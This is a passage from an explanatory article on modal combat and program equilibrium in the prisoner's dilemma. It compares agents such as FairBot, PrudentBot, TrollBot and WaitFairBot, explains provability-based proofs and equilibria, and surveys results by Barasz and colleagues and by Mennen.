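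Under a length limit, PrudentBot's second test uses PA+1 for a different reason, which is to keep the proof short. FairBot_k's search is finite, so PA can prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot by going through the whole search, but that proof would be enormous. PA+1 has a short proof because it assumes that PA is consistent, which implies that PA has no proof of any length that DefectBot cooperates.

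Searching every text of up to k characters still takes time that grows exponentially with k. One participant in the discussion of the 2013 announcement proposed that a program include a proof about its own behaviour in its source code, so that opponents only have to check it. This would help most with facts that don't depend on the opponent, such as how the program treats DefectBot. The commenter who talked of coding a tournament suggested giving agents a theorem prover that always stops and never confirms a falsehood, but needn't be good at finding proofs. A FairBot with a weak prover would miss chances to cooperate, but no opponent could exploit it.

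### Simulation instead of proof

The other option is to simulate the opponent, as the ε-grounded Fair Bot does. A participant described this program before the 2013 contest under the name MimicBot, and Caspar Oesterheld published it in 2019. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations averages 1/ε in length. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and all the others copy that move.

An opponent that always defects against MimicBot earns 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. An opponent that always cooperates earns 2, so cooperating is better when ε is below one half.

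MimicBot cooperates with CooperateBot, just as FairBot does. Adding PrudentBot's second check is harder than it looks. Suppose the program cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise first runs its opponent against DefectBot. If the opponent cooperates there, the program defects, and if not, it copies the opponent's move as before. When it plays a copy of itself, the copy will sometimes cooperate with DefectBot by chance and fail the check. The probability p that the program cooperates with its copy satisfies

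p = ε + (1 − ε)² p

which gives p = 1/(2 − ε). For small ε, the program cooperates with itself only about half the time, because a failed check is about as likely as the lucky cooperation that would end the chain.

HonoreDB's rule mostly fixes this by running the check twice and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot both times. A copy now fails by chance with probability ε² instead of ε, and p rises to 1/(1 + ε − ε²). When ε is 0.01, p is about 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single check. Like MimicBot, the program is still slightly exploitable.

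## Why no modal agent is best against every opponent

PrudentBot is unexploitable, so no opponent can earn 3 points from it. The most an opponent can get is 2, through mutual cooperation. If both players submit PrudentBot, each earns that maximum, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. FairBot is unexploitable too, so PrudentBot against FairBot is another equilibrium.

Alex Mennen, who ran the 2013 contest, points out in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* that PrudentBot against FairBot is a *strong* Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group of players can all gain by switching strategies together. The two programs cooperate, which gives them 4 points in total, while exploitation gives only 3, so neither score can rise without the other falling. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would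 gain by switching to cooperation together.

An equilibrium only shows that each program is a best reply to the other. FairBot against FairBot and CliqueBot against CliqueBot are also equilibria. No program meets the much stronger standard of being a best reply to every opponent. For any program X, there is a program Y that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 1 point against Y, while any other program that defects against Y earns 3. Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) had already reached similar conclusions about games between machines that read each other's code.

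Y recognises X by its source code, which a modal agent can't do, so one modal agent might still be best against all other modal agents. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which this could be true and found several obstacles.

### Opponents that punish

If two modal agents X and Y behave differently against some modal agent, then, according to Barasz and colleagues, some modal agent Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. This is easy to prove using the worlds from the previous section. Suppose X cooperates with an agent W and Y defects against W.

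1. X's move against W settles at some world N, so PA+N proves that X cooperates with W.
2. Let Z cooperate with an opponent if and only if PA+N proves that the opponent cooperates with W. This is a modal agent, because one box can express provability in PA+N.
3. Z cooperates with X. It defects against Y, because PA+N is sound and can't prove the false statement that Y cooperates with W.

If X is the one that defects against W, Z can instead look for a proof that its opponent defects against W. An agent earns at least 2 points when its opponent cooperates and at most 1 when its opponent defects. So if two modal agents ever behave differently, each of them outscores the other against some opponent.

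The group's favourite example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

TB(X) = C ↔ □[X(DB) = C]

No unexploitable agent can get TrollBot to cooperate, because an agent that cooperates with DefectBot is being exploited by it.

A small round robin shows how this affects a ranking. Each program plays every program in the first four columns once, including a copy of itself. The last column gives a program's score against each TrollBot added to the tournament.

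| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total | Per TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

PrudentBot wins if there are no TrollBots. With four TrollBots, CooperateBot ties with it at 12 points, and with five TrollBots, CooperateBot leads 14 to 13.

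The TrollBots score badly. Each earns 2 points from CooperateBot and 1 from everyone else, including the other TrollBots, so it always finishes 3 points behind PrudentBot. A commenter on the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues argued that TrollBots would nearly die out in a population where programs reproduce according to their scores. The table supports this, since DefectBot scores the same as TrollBot against every program here except CooperateBot, against which it scores more. But the argument doesn't apply to a single contest, where someone can enter five TrollBots for any reason.

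Another reader of LaVictoire's announcement found a less contrived family of opponents with a similar effect. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level N simulates its opponent playing against level N−1, then copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects back. Level 2 copies that defection, and the same happens at each higher level. PrudentBot therefore earns 3 points against level 0 and 1 point against every level above it.

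FairBot cooperates with level 0, so level 1 cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this, so FairBot cooperates with level 1 too, and the same reasoning applies at each higher level. FairBot earns 2 points at every level. Over levels 0 to 2 it scores 6 points in total to PrudentBot's 5, and its lead grows by one point with each further level.

An unexploitable program that defects against CooperateBot, at level 0, can't cooperate at any higher level. Each higher-level opponent copies the program's move against the level below, so the first time the program cooperated, its opponent would defect. One participant suggested accepting that single loss by defecting at level 0 and cooperating from level 1 on. This program scores 3, then 0, then 2 at every later level. Its total overtakes PrudentBot's once the levels go up to 3, but stays a point behind FairBot's.

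LaVictoire replied that this was a nice example of agents punishing you for playing correctly against other agents. He was happy to defect against the whole family unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks occur naturally. The reader answered that if your opponent is at level 630, you should seriously consider that you are inside someone's simulation. Another participant reduced the problem to two programs: BabyBear, which does whatever it does, and MamaBear, which cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. How you should treat BabyBear then depends on how many MamaBears there are, which you can't work out by logic alone.

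### Opponents that only look like FairBot

A modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that provably always act alike, as CliqueBot showed. Its formula depends only on their moves, so the agent sometimes misses an important difference between them.

An example from Barasz and colleagues is JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*:

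JB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, because each cooperates with X exactly when it finds a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. For JustBot, though, this condition is about how X treats a different program. An ordinary program can exploit this by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates, while the program defects and earns 3 points.

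No modal agent can exploit JustBot. A modal agent that defects against JustBot also defects against FairBot, so JustBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects as well. PrudentBot cooperates with JustBot and gets 2 points, the most that any modal agent can get against it. Some programs that are not modal agents can still exploit JustBot, even though it behaves exactly like FairBot, which is unexploitable.

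### Opponents that need stronger proofs

A modal agent looks for proofs only up to some fixed level of the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. WaitFairBot is a family of agents designed to be just out of reach. Writing □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its definition for each whole number K is

WFB_K(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB_K) = C])

The first part states that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves that X cooperates. If PA is sound, the first part is true, so WaitFairBot_K acts like a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. But the first part makes it harder to prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates, because any such proof also proves that PA+K is consistent, which PA+K itself can't prove.

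PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates. No such proof exists for WaitFairBot_K, even when K is 0. PrudentBot therefore defects, WaitFairBot_K defects too, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+m does better, but it cooperates with WaitFairBot_K only when K is below m.

Strengthening PrudentBot's first test in the same way has a price. PrudentBot(1,2) does cooperate with WaitFairBot_0, but not with the original PrudentBot.

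Barasz and colleagues claim that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They give only a sketch of a proof, in a footnote, because the full version took up too much room. The worlds give a short argument:

1. At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, just like DefectBot.
2. A modal agent's move at any world depends only on lower worlds. At world K, then, it treats WaitFairBot_K as it treats DefectBot.
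3. If it defects against DefectBot, that move settles at some world n. For every K from n upwards, it defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
4. WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at world K and at every world from there up to the present one. It therefore never cooperates with this agent.

CooperateBot, by contrast, gets mutual cooperation from every WaitFairBot, since PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. A reply in the discussion of the 2013 announcement pointed out that if an agent cooperated by default when it couldn't predict its opponent, people would be encouraged to write unpredictable programs that defect.

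A simpler example from the same discussion is that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. UnfairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X *defects* against UnfairBot. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent makes the same move there against every opponent. That move would have to be C for FairBot's proof to exist and D for UnfairBot's.

DefectBot earns 3 points against UnfairBot, while PrudentBot earns 1. CooperateBot earns 2 against FairBot, which is the most any agent can earn. Each opponent has a best reply among modal agents, but no modal agent is a best reply to both. Unlike TrollBot, neither opponent bases its move on how the other player treats third parties, so this failure would remain even if punishing agents for that treatment were banned. An ordinary program can be a best reply to both by defecting when it sees UnfairBot's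 source code and cooperating with everyone else, but DefectBot then exploits it.

### Whether PrudentBot is good enough

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be "good enough" against the modal agents it might meet in practice. They expect some opponents whose moves don't depend on predicting anyone, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and others whose moves depend on predictions in a sensible way, like FairBot and PrudentBot. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They would like a formal version of this argument but don't have one.

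The argument is reasonable for TrollBot and JustBot, which nobody trying to win would submit. It is weaker for the double-box FairBot and PrudentBot(1,2), which are small variations on FairBot and PrudentBot that someone could easily write. PrudentBot defects against both, and using a larger number in its second test fixes those two matches but not the ones against the WaitFairBots.

Punishing those who exploit the helpless, as MamaBear does, is also a plausible policy. A commenter on the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues noted that many people consider certain strategies unfair for cultural or biological reasons, and that unfamiliar opponents might punish strategies for no reason you can see. The commenter concluded that how often this happens is a scientific question rather than a philosophical one. If MamaBear is common enough, defecting against CooperateBot is a mistake.

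The argument that TrollBots would die out assumes that evolution determines the field of opponents. Another commenter used evolution to argue against PrudentBot. In a population of PrudentBots, a mutant FairBot earns as much as everyone else, so FairBots can spread by chance. CooperateBots can then spread among the FairBots in the same way, and once there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots take over. A population of CliqueBots is stable because it immediately punishes every mutant.

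The commenter conceded that the outcome depends on how mutation works. However, PrudentBot earns one point more than FairBot from every CooperateBot it meets, so if a few CooperateBots kept appearing, they would keep favouring PrudentBot over FairBot.

One participant proposed judging programs by their average score against all opponents, with shorter programs counting as more common. TrollBot would then be a problem, because its definition is shorter than PrudentBot's. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether any weaker notion of optimality is both achievable and worth having. They also mention allowing agents to make statements about all other agents, which modal formulas can't do. For example, an agent might cooperate only with opponents that it can prove to be unexploitable. Allowing such statements could remove some of the obstacles, though LaVictoire warned that it might bring new ones.

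### Other games

In some other games, modal combat doesn't even have an equilibrium like the one PrudentBot provides in the prisoner's dilemma. The matching pennies result in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* implies that there is no Nash equilibrium in that game, because the agents themselves can't toss a coin. If they could, every game of this kind would have an equilibrium.

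A game in which three pirates divide ten gold coins by majority vote has no strong equilibrium, even if the pirates can randomise. Whatever the division, two of them can do better by agreeing to split the third one's share.

Mennen also changes the prisoner's dilemma so that exploiting a cooperator earns 10 points instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium at 2 points each, but both players could now do better. If each tossed a coin to choose between CooperateBot and DefectBot, they would average 3.25. They would do best if exactly one exploited the other, with each equally likely to be the exploiter, for an average of 5 points each.

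Modal agents can arrange this without communicating. One player chooses at random between two agents that make different moves at world 0. That world never occurs, so the move itself doesn't lower the player's payoff, but the other player's agent can still reason about it and use it as a signal. The other player chooses at random between two agents that respond to the signal in opposite ways. The combination of agents determines which player exploits the other.

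This simple scheme isn't an equilibrium, because a player who switches to DefectBot exploits both of the first player's agents. Mennen repairs it with an infinite series of agents, each of which also checks how its opponent plays against the earlier ones, and this gives an equilibrium worth 5 points to each player. The series has to be infinite. Mennen proves that a player with any limit on the rank of their agents can't average more than 2 points in equilibrium.
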